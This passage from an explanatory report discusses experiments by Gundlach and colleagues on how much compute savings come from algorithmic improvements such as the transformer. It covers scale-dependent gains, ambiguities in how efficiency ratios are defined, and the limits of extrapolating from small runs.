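Experiments avoid the problem with public records, because researchers know how much compute they used and can change one thing at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the tested improvements, including the switch from an LSTM (an older type of network) to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so multiplying the savings claimed for individual techniques can greatly exaggerate the total.

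The saving from the transformer also grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29x as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute levels of 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, that is about four-fifths of the 22,000x from the 2024 study. The transformer and a better balance between parameters and training data accounted for 88% of the 3,360x gain on the same scale.

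Between the two measurements of the LSTM, the efficiency gain rose from 7.9x to 29x with no new algorithm, because the models were trained with more compute. Dividing by the growth in compute attributes that rise to algorithms, although it wouldn't have happened without the extra compute. If much of the measured gain depends on compute growth in this way, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow efficiency gains, and a forecast that held the gain at 6x a year would be too optimistic.

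*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes a related problem. An analyst can measure how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one, or how much less the new method needs to match the old one. The two results are the same if the saving is constant, but here they could be 29x and 7.9x.

The experiments are also seriously limited in scale. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10²³, and nobody has shown that the trends continue that far. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small-scale tests in which a University of Chicago team also found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This supports the general idea but not the figure of 3,360x.

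Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better training data or post-training either, and Ho suspects that data explains much of the recent progress. At 10x a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a gain he finds hard to explain by changes in model design. Testing this would require training old and new designs on old and new data, at several much larger scales. Gundlach's team kept its runs small because it was short of compute.
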